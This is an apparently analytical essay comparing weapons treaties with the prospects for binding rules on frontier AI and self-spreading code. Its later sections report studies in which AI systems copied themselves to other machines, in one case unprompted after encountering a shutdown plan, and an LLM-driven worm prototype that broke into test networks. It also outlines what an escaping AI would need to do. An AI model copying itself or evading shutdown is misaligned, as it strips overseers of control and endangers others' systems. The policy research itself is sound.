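The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly violated it. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the program at the end of 1971, as negotiators were finishing the treaty. The program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight plants for wartime production. Together, these plants could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of being ordered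 to. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the program by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

The convention had been in force for more than fourteen years when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the work. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the program but repeatedly denied it existed. His successor in Moscow, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted it in 1992 under American pressure. According to Leitenberg, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

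The Soviet program complicates explanations based on military value, because the two superpowers judged similar weapons very differently. Geography may have been part of the reason. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States except for Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. The United States had given up weapons it did not want, and its European allies bore more of the risk of Soviet cheating.

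Without inspections, a state that complies also has trouble proving it. After November 1969, as part of a deception campaign run by American agencies, a double agent told Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. Other parts of the American government did not learn of these messages until 1971, when the deception stopped. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that the deception did not cause the Soviet violation. But Soviet officials could not send inspectors to check whether the story was true.

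Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. The United States had secret defensive research to protect, but it had given up its biological arsenal three decades earlier. A government can therefore refuse inspections without having a weapon it wants to keep, so a refusal is weaker evidence for the state-interest explanation.

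The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are still discussing compliance and verification, one of seven subjects before a working group on the convention. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group met in August 2026 and had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations. A review conference will consider the results in 2027.

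### Chemical weapons, mines, lasers and space

Chemical weapons kept some military value throughout the twentieth century. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas slows an army, because soldiers in gas masks see less, breathe with difficulty and shoot less accurately. Fear of retaliation did much to restrain the use of chemical weapons. In the Second World War, Germany used poison gas extensively, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

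In 1969, the American argument for keeping chemical weapons depended on a possible war in Europe in which both sides would use gas but not nuclear weapons. By 1993, when states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union had collapsed and that war had become much less likely, which probably made the ban easier for Washington to accept. The convention also allowed inspections of private factories, so the United States did not have to rely on Russia's word. Either the reduced threat of war or the inspections could have been decisive.

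The Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines, is the clearest case of a treaty that succeeded without the major powers. In 1980 states agreed on rules for placing mines, such as marking minefields near towns, but many armies ignored them. By the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries and were killing thousands of civilians. Private campaigners demanded a complete ban. The UN talks required consensus, and only 14 states supported a ban, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately. In 1997, 122 of them signed the treaty.

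The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaty, but it still had a large effect, since states have removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. Support has weakened where mines seem useful again. Russian forces have used at least seven types in Ukraine since the 2022 invasion, according to Human Rights Watch, which Scharre and Lamberth cite. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty. Their governments valued mines more because they had become more afraid of invasion, although mines were no less cruel and no harder to count than when these countries joined.

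Blinding lasers are the opposite case, because states banned them before any army had used them widely. In the early 1990s, the technology seemed close to producing weapons that could permanently blind soldiers. The 1995 protocol forbids the use of lasers specifically designed to permanently blind the unaided eye. It does not provide for inspections, and many armed forces could build such a weapon, but Scharre and Lamberth found that none had fielded one. They think the ban works partly because it is narrow. An army may still use a laser that temporarily dazzles an enemy, which gives it a similar advantage.

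The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place weapons of mass destruction in space. At the time, only the United States and the Soviet Union could realistically have done so, and each already had ground-based missiles that could reach the other. States can watch one another's launches, but they cannot easily see what is inside a satellite. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Russia denied it, but the treaty may still face a serious test.

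### Comparing the five cases with worms

| Case | Value to the major powers | Ease of checking | Private ownership | Harm before the treaty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low in American eyes, high in Soviet ones | Very hard; no inspections | Many private laboratories and drug companies | Japanese attacks in China in the Second World War; little afterwards | The major powers joined, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
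| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Moderate, and probably lower after the Cold War | Hard, but inspectors can visit factories | Extensive | Very high in the First World War; high again in the Iran–Iraq war | The major powers joined; some states, such as Syria, have still used gas |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | High enough that they kept them | Moderate; states report on their stockpiles | Little, since armies hold the mines | Very high, mostly to civilians | Most states joined; the United States, Russia and China did not |
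| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low, because dazzling lasers remain legal | Hard before use; no inspections | Many private laser makers | Almost none | The major powers joined, and no army is known to have fielded them |
| Weapons of mass destruction in space, 1967 | Low, because missiles on the ground could do the work | Launches are easy to see, their contents are not | Little in 1967 | None | The major powers joined; no known deployment |
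| Worms | High for attacks on isolated networks, lower for most other work | Very hard before release, often easier afterwards | Extensive | Billions of dollars, but no death firmly traced to a worm | No binding peacetime rule |

How much the major powers valued a weapon matches their decisions better than anything else in the table. They joined the bans on weapons they did not think they needed and stayed out of the ban on mines. The Soviet Union is the exception, since it signed a ban on weapons it valued, but it kept them anyway.

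Other weapons treaties fit the remaining explanations less well. States banned biological weapons and blinding lasers without inspections, and they banned chemical weapons even though private companies owned much of the chemical industry. They agreed to the laser and space bans before anyone had been hurt, while the three major powers stayed out of the mine ban despite thousands of civilian deaths. The laser and space bans are exceptions to the Pentagon lawyers' observation that treaties usually come after the harm.

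Harm did matter to the governments that signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Many of them had little need for mines, and campaigners gave them a strong reason to act. This suggests that the small number of people hurt by worms only partly explains the lack of a ban. A worm that killed hospital patients might lead many countries to sign one, but the countries with the best worms might still stay out.

The mine treaty also suggests that opponents could not have stopped willing governments from making a treaty on worms. The UN's Global Mechanism on information security works by consensus, as the mine talks did, and no group of states has tried to negotiate a ban outside it. A worm treaty would have had less direct effect than the mine treaty. Dozens of countries had mines to destroy, but probably only a few have built worms, and those few would have had to join for the treaty to have a direct effect.

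Scharre and Lamberth's account fits most of the table. They were right to put value first, but checking seems to matter more to whether states comply with a ban than to whether they sign it. They count the Biological Weapons Convention among the most successful agreements, with some violators. By their own standard, a treaty succeeds only if it restrains what states do. Their rating is therefore generous, because one of the convention's two most important members expanded its biological weapons program after signing.

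### How far the comparison can go

Five cases chosen from a long history cannot establish a rule, and two other treaties fit the pattern less well. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, and in 1987 they banned a whole class of missiles that both had deployed. These weapons were valuable, but only two countries had to agree, and each could check on the other with satellites or inspectors. Good verification can therefore make it possible to limit valuable weapons, at least between two rivals. Worms meet neither condition, because many countries can write them and a state can hide them in an ordinary office.

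Judging a weapon's value after the fact can also make the explanation circular. If the only evidence that blinding lasers had little value is that states gave them up, then their low value can't explain why states did so. The biological case avoids this problem because American officials wrote down their opinion of the weapons' value before the decision. The laser and space codings in the table rest on a weaker argument, that armed forces had another way of doing nearly the same thing.

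The horror of a weapon is also hard to measure. Scharre and Lamberth admit that states do not always decide logically which weapons are inhumane. For example, armies generally do not use bullets that expand in the body, but police forces regularly do. Early taboos tend to produce later ones. The old prohibition on poison probably helped both the biological and the chemical bans, but no comparable prohibition existed for computer code.

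*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives nearly the same conditions for successful arms control as Scharre and Lamberth do, but the two texts share sources, so neither independently confirms the other. The 2020 paper takes its conditions from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and Sean Watts and from Scharre himself. Scharre and Lamberth also built their account on Crootof's and Watts's work.

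### Worms that states can aim

In early 2003 a defence official could have described worms much as the National Security Council's staff had described biological weapons in 1969. The Slammer worm had just spread around the world in minutes, and whoever released it could not control where it went. By the staff's reasoning, such a weapon was a good candidate for a ban because a state would lose little by giving it up.

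Stuxnet's payload acted only in one kind of plant, which suggested that a state could aim self-spreading code. As Lin notes, programmers can choose whether to limit self-propagation. Someone who releases a contagious germ has no control over where it stops. Lin also notes that there is a well-established consensus that anyone who uses a biological weapon is in the wrong, but that governments have reached no such agreement about cyber weapons. In Scharre and Lamberth's terms, worms had gained military value but not the horror that might have outweighed it.

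The public learned about Stuxnet in 2010, but the makers of fast16 had built a carefully confined worm by 2005. By then, at least one government had probably decided that it could control self-spreading code. If so, any period when every major power considered worms useless had ended before most diplomats knew that a state had built one.

However, only Stuxnet's payload was well aimed, and NotPetya damaged bystanders around the world. If the comparison with biological weapons holds, a ban on worms like NotPetya should attract more support than a ban on all self-spreading code. No state has proposed even the narrower ban, which counts against the idea that a weapon's low value is enough by itself to produce a ban. The United States renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, and this made a treaty much easier to reach. No government has publicly renounced worms,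 and one that denies having released a worm can hardly promise to give them up.

A narrower ban would also be harder to write. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans usually work better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances but not others. Submarines are their best example. Before the First World War, the law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and provide for its crew's safety. A submarine that surfaced to warn a ship lost its concealment and was easy to ram, and it had no room for the merchant crew. Germany followed the rules at first and then abandoned them. States reaffirmed them in the 1930s, but the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

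A ban on badly aimed worms might do better than the submarine rules did. It would apply in peacetime, when Scharre and Lamberth think states can follow complicated rules more easily. The submarine rules took away what made submarines useful, whereas an attacker who wants to stay hidden already has a reason to keep a worm inside the target's network. The United States has accepted a similar limit in space. In 2022 it promised not to test missiles by destroying satellites, because the debris can stay in orbit for years and endanger everyone's spacecraft. The promise is voluntary and lets the United States keep the missiles.

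Negotiators have also made a partial ban look complete by putting the exceptions in the definition. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its parties to use cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives, under any circumstances. But its definition of a cluster munition excludes a weapon with fewer than ten explosives if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Australia made sure that the definition excluded an artillery shell it already owned.

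A treaty on worms could use the same method, banning worms except those that attack only one kind of target and stop spreading on their own. Stuxnet's makers could have argued that its built-in limits met both conditions.

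## Do states value frontier AI as they valued cyber weapons?

In 1969 American officials wrote down what they thought biological weapons were worth before the United States gave them up. No government has published a comparable paper about frontier AI, so outsiders must infer how much governments value it from what they buy, restrict and refuse to sign. Outsiders have more evidence than they had about cyber weapons in 1998, partly because private companies build the models and sometimes argue with governments in court.

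### What governments use the models for

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month earlier Anthropic had introduced versions of its model Claude for US national security agencies, meant for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning.

A general-purpose model can also do much of the work of an offensive cyber program. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including finding flaws and writing exploits. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes returned passwords that did not work. Even so, such help would be very useful to an agency short of hackers, as the NSA was in 2011.

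A frontier model is worth at least part of what a state's cyber tools are worth, plus whatever it adds to the rest of the armed forces and the economy. A government can delete a worm without losing anything else, but if it deletes a model that writes exploits, it may also lose a tool it uses for ordinary work such as writing payroll software.

### Who controls the models

Anthropic let national security agencies use Claude, but its contracts prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then gave its offices at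 most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the later court opinion.

Anthropic sued, and lost on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Two of the three judges found that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk. They accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's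 Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court probably will, because it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

The Pentagon was willing to lose Claude, one of the leading models, rather than let its supplier limit how it was used. This suggests that the Pentagon highly values freedom of action, much as its lawyers did in 1999. The case is weaker evidence of how it would view a treaty. A government can object to a company's veto without wanting to do what the company forbids, and it might still accept the same limit if a rival did too. The Pentagon also had three other suppliers under contract, so losing Claude constrained it much less than a general limit on military AI would have.

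The US government has restricted frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

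An agency that gets a model a month before everyone else can check it for dangers and warn companies about the flaws it finds. It could also keep some of those flaws for its own hackers. The public cannot tell how the government divides its effort between these two uses, since the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would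 remain freely exportable.

Both governments are so far willing to burden their own AI companies, but neither the American withdrawal order nor the Chinese draft limits what the government itself may do with a model. States likewise restricted private hackers but not their own use of worms.

### The votes on military AI

On 6 November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where Russia had raised information weapons in 1998, voted on two resolutions about military AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, gives the results:

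| Subject | For | Against | Abstentions | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 166 | 5 | 5 | Efforts to address opportunities and challenges, and a three-day exchange of views in 2026 |
| AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons | 115 | 8 | 44 | Joint study of the risks, and immediate steps by nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control |

The United States and Russia opposed both. Burundi, Israel and North Korea joined them in voting against the first.

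Neither resolution was binding or would have required anyone to give up a weapon. The American delegation warned that the first could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States had made a similar choice in 1999 about principles on information security.

The value of military AI does not explain the vote by itself, since the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. The technology had become more useful by the following year, but the larger change was a new president who wanted American dominance in AI and distrusted international regulation. In 2021, a new administration had moved in the opposite direction and joined the Paris Call. State interest may limit what any American government will accept, but within that limit a lot depends on who is in office.

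### The conference on autonomous weapons

A stronger test came in Geneva in November 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met to decide whether to negotiate on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The convention, whose protocols include a ban on blinding lasers, has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. Seven parties, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed talks on a legally binding agreement. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to a count by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

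Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last days:

| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with weaker alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
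| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

The adopted text does not mention prohibitions and leaves the instrument's legal status open. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but any party can block that.

Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, and the article's title blames two countries. Most of the obstruction it describes came from Russia, which held up the agenda on the first day and refused the word "negotiate" on the last. The American position was milder. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), written before the final text was known, reported that the United States wanted to continue working by consensus towards a non-binding instrument. The United States also prefers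 a non-binding instrument for cyber operations.

Russia still wants binding rules on cybersecurity, but its foreign ministry called restrictions on autonomous weapons "premature", the word the United States used against Russia's own proposal in 1999. This difference fits the state-interest explanation, because Russia is fighting a war in which both sides use large numbers of drones and would gain from making them less dependent on operators. It fits less well with the idea that Russia generally prefers binding law.

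These weapons are only indirect evidence about frontier AI. A drone that recognises a tank can use a small program on a cheap chip, so a state could ban such drones without limiting its frontier models, or the reverse. The conference does show that two major powers resist binding rules on AI when it has an immediate military use, even when most other parties want such rules. The supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as happened with the mine treaty, but at least Russia would not join them.

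### What the United States and China have told each other

The United States and China, the two countries with the most capable models, discussed AI repeatedly in 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping talked about guardrails in Beijing in May, but nobody signed anything (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, officials held what Roytburg calls the countries' first AI dialogue (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

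The summit in Washington later that month produced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

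The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a speech on 10 November in which Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

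The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then spoke only of major military operations. A missile battery that fires by itself at one incoming drone would break the first version of the promise but possibly not the second.

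Relying on one side's account warrants some caution. In September the White House said the U.S. and Chinese governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), confirmed the same dialogue the next day but called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

If Bessent's account is right, the United States has accepted from China something close to what it voted against at the UN. The 2025 resolution on nuclear command asked for human control over nuclear weapons, and President Biden had agreed with Xi in November 2024 that humans should decide whether to use them. The United States seems able to accept this commitment as a political promise between two countries, but it rejects a UN process that might turn it into a rule. It has taken the same position on attacks against critical infrastructure.

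China's greater interest in coordination also fits a 1999 prediction by the Pentagon's lawyers that countries behind in a military technology would want to restrict it. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. But Xi has not publicly offered a binding limit on China's own models, so it is hard to know how much China would give up.

### Uncontrolled spread and capability

A treaty on frontier AI could limit what models can do, for example by capping the computing power used to train them. It could also address loss of control, where nobody can effectively direct or stop an AI system. A rule on loss of control might forbid states from building or releasing a system that copies itself from computer to computer and that nobody can shut down.

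Some governments wanted worms that spread by themselves, but no government is known to want an AI that it cannot control. States might therefore give up very little by accepting a rule on uncontrolled spread, as the United States gave up little by accepting the ban on biological weapons.

The inequality p × H > V + T, which compares the harm a limit removes with the value of what a state gives up (V) and the burden of inspections (T), can show how far apart the two rules may be. All the numbers here are invented:

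| Rule | Benefit (p × H) | Cost (V + T) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on capability | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 30 + 1 = 31 | Refuse |
| Ban on AI that nobody can stop | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Accept |
| The same ban, but the state wants agents that spread in a rival's networks | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Refuse |
| The same ban with limits on development to enforce it | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Refuse |

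The limit on capability removes six times as much harm as the simple ban, but the state refuses it because the models are worth so much. The state accepts the simple ban only as long as this means giving up nothing useful.

The two governments' statements in 2026 are consistent with the first two rows. They agreed to warn each other of incidents and, by Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in major military actions, but they did not agree to slow AI. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, had judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but thought the two leaders might cooperate on the most dangerous risks. These statements are limited evidence, because governments can easily make non-binding promises on any subject.

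A ban on something nobody wants may also change very little. Governments already have their own reasons to keep their AI under control, just as airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. A law adds a duty to take precautions that a company in a hurry might skip. For AI, these could include testing whether a model tries to copy itself, guarding the files that contain it and keeping a reliable way to shut it down. A state racing a rival might neglect all of these unless the rival had to take them too. The rule is therefore useful mainly because it requires these precautions, which are also the part that takes money and time.

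Some precautions would in effect limit capability. An AI that escapes has to find flaws in other people's computers, break in, install itself and avoid notice. A good hacking agent needs the same skills, and in experiments some models have already copied themselves to other machines. A rule banning every model with these skills would remove much of what makes frontier AI attractive to an intelligence agency. A narrower rule could allow the skills but require safeguards. States would give up less under the narrower rule, but it would fail if the safeguards failed.

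### Agents that spread on purpose

A state might also want some of the behaviour the rule forbids. Stuxnet's programmers had to plan every step in advance, but an AI agent could explore an isolated network and decide for itself what to do next. This would make it much more useful than any worm so far to a planner who wants to reach such a network.

The most capable models currently need expensive specialised hardware and would not fit on an ordinary office computer. An agent that spreads through a rival's network would therefore more likely consist of small programs that get their instructions from a model on the attacker's own servers. The attacker could stop it by switching off those servers, which might satisfy a rule against uncontrolled spread. This design would not work on a network with no outside connection, however, so a state attacking one would need a smaller model that travels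 with the code and that nobody could recall.

The attackers behind Agent.btz and NotPetya accepted a similar risk of losing control. They need not have wanted to lose it, but both cases show that some attackers will accept the risk when they expect most of the damage to fall on other people. The Soviet Union took a similar risk with its biological weapons. A government's sincere wish to keep control of its AI may therefore offer less protection than it seems to, because the officers who plan an operation may believe they have enough control when they do not.

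The exception could be written into the definition of what is banned, as it was for cluster munitions. A treaty might allow an agent that spreads only inside one target network, stops by a fixed date and cannot rewrite its own limits. Stuxnet had the first two kinds of limit and still spread far beyond its target. An agent that can choose its own route is harder than a worm to confine with conditions written in advance, because states would use it for its ability to find ways around obstacles.

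The incident channel has a related weakness, which is that it may work less well for military models than for commercial ones. If an American agency's AI agent escaped into hospital networks in several countries, a quick warning to Beijing would help China protect its own hospitals. But China would also learn what the agent can do and where to look for a copy, and Washington would be admitting to an operation it might prefer to deny. A company's accident would be easier to report.

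### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Under one well-known proposal, AI would make offensive cyber tools more valuable. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that a state with a decisive lead in AI could dominate everyone else, or lose control of its system and endanger everyone, including itself. Either way, its rivals would have reason to stop it.

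Rival states could start by spying on a state's AI project. If it looked dangerous, they could secretly corrupt its training, then openly attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. A state that expects this will not try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They want to make it more stable by having states explain how they would escalate, keep data centres away from cities and show one another more of what they are doing.

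A government that adopted this strategy would need access to its rival's data centres before a crisis, so its hackers would have to break in during peacetime and stay there. In the example from the section on state interest, a treaty on cyber weapons removed 60 percent of a harm of 10, so the state would gain 6 from the treaty and lose 5 by giving up its tools. If the need for sabotage raised the value of those tools by 2, the state would lose 7, more than it gained, and would refuse the treaty.

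Self-spreading code could be especially useful for such sabotage because the most secret AI projects may run on isolated networks, where attackers have had no easy substitute for worms. A modern version of fast16 might quietly spoil a training run instead of a nuclear simulation, and the engineers could spend months looking for an error in their own work.

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), objects to the proposal because a state may not be able to see how close its rival is, so it could strike too early or too late. Progress can come from better methods, which satellites cannot photograph, as well as from bigger data centres. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War each side threatened to retaliate after an attack,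 whereas under this proposal a state attacks first to prevent something its rival may not have been about to do.

Cyber sabotage may also be too weak to deter anyone. Many cyber tools work only once, and a company that keeps copies of its work in several places could repair the damage and resume training. If an attack delays a project by only a few weeks, a government that believes the project will bring world dominance will accept the delay. The tools would then be less useful than the proposal assumes, so the extra obstacle to a treaty would be smaller. But states would also be closer to using bombs.

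Supporters can answer that the threat of sabotage might make agreement on AI easier. A government that expects to lose its project to sabotage gives up less by accepting a limit on it. The threat therefore lowers V for a treaty on capability, though it raises V for a treaty on cyber weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's project without revealing its secrets. No government has publicly adopted the strategy, so we don't know whether states would follow that path.

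A narrow rule on uncontrolled spread would not affect most of these plans, because a saboteur who breaks into one data centre by hand does not need code that nobody can stop. It would conflict with plans that needed a worm. Sabotage would also interfere with the incident channel. When a powerful model starts to behave strangely, its developers have to work out quickly whether they made a mistake or a foreign agency tampered with it, and an agency that had done so would be unlikely to tell them through the channel.

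## Do the other explanations hold for frontier AI?

The largest AI models need data centres, but smaller ones run on ordinary computers. Several research groups have tested whether these smaller models can copy themselves from one machine to another. A binding rule could cover the training of the largest models, the spread of small ones, or both. The explanations for why no binding rule covers worms apply very differently to a rule on training than to a rule on spread.

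### What self-spreading AI can do

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 AI systems at Fudan University in Shanghai. They told each system to copy itself onto another device, without explaining how, and gave it ten attempts. A copy counted only if it worked and did not depend on the original. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

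The researchers gave these systems access to the target, a simulated machine on the researchers' own server, so the test covers installing a copy but not finding or attacking a victim. Pan and colleagues also describe cases in which a system doing unrelated work encountered a plan to shut it down and copied itself without being instructed to. This can evidently happen in a scenario designed to provoke it, but nobody knows how often it would happen elsewhere. All the models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the 21 failures are weak evidence about current ones.

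In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues added the step of breaking into computers. Their prototype, built mainly at the University of Toronto, uses an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) to examine each computer it reaches and devise an attack for it, rather than relying on a fixed exploit. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

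The prototype ran 15 times, for a week each time, in an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 virtual computers. On average it took full control of 23 computers and copied itself to 20. Only 44 percent of its attempts to break in succeeded, but other copies kept trying the computers where earlier attempts had failed. It also read published warnings about flaws that had become public only after the model was trained, and exploited those flaws.

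The test network was easy to attack. Every computer had at least one flaw that an attacker could use, none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. Real companies leave some computers in that state, but the worm would have to find them among many that are better protected. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of processors, so these runs did not test whether the worm could set up the model on captured hardware. In a separate test, it did so in 22 of 32 attempts. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect.

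*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by Anthropic in October 2026, covers two experiments that are easy to confuse. In the first, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, because no single box had enough memory for it. The boxes cost about 55 dollars each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The model produced 0.39 tokens, or short pieces of text, a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). At that speed, a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes. The model ran on these boxes but did not spread to them.

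The spreading happened in the second experiment, which used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers put a worm on one and told it to set up a working model on the others. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not complete the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

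The worm needed no password to get into these devices, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also noted that Anthropic had removed some security steps. The researchers call the results an upper bound and write, as Saxton quotes them, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Anthropic sells access to its models and competes with free ones, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about free models. Its experiments are still useful evidence because they show which steps small models can already do and which they cannot.

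None of the three groups tested a model that fits on cheap devices, breaks through ordinary defences and then keeps itself going. But the parts exist, and they differ enough from a frontier model in a data centre that the old explanations need two separate answers:

| Explanation | Worms | Training frontier models | Small AI that spreads by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks are hard to trace | Partly true, and less so since about 2014 | Matters little, since a data centre has a known owner | Probably truer, since an outbreak may be an accident |
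| Compliance is hard to check | True before release | Less true, if states build the tools | True before release |
| Private firms are in the way | Mostly untrue of promises by governments | Less true, since few firms are involved | Truer of cleaning up than of promises by governments |
| Few people were hurt | True so far | True so far, but experts disagree widely about the future | True so far |
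| Technicians repair the damage quickly | Often true | Does not apply directly | Probably less true |

### How inspectors could check a data centre

Unlike writing a worm, training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mainly by researchers at RAND, asked how states could use this to check one another. Inspectors would have to confirm that the work an operator declares is what it appears to be, and that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. The paper sets out six ways of getting evidence:

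- Security features inside the chips could log what they do.
- Devices on the cables between chips could intercept the data passing through, so that inspectors could compare it with the declaration.
- Sensors could measure physical signs of activity such as power use, while inspectors repeat parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.
- Employees could report violations through protected channels.
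- Inspectors could interview employees.
- Each country's intelligence agencies could look for violations themselves.

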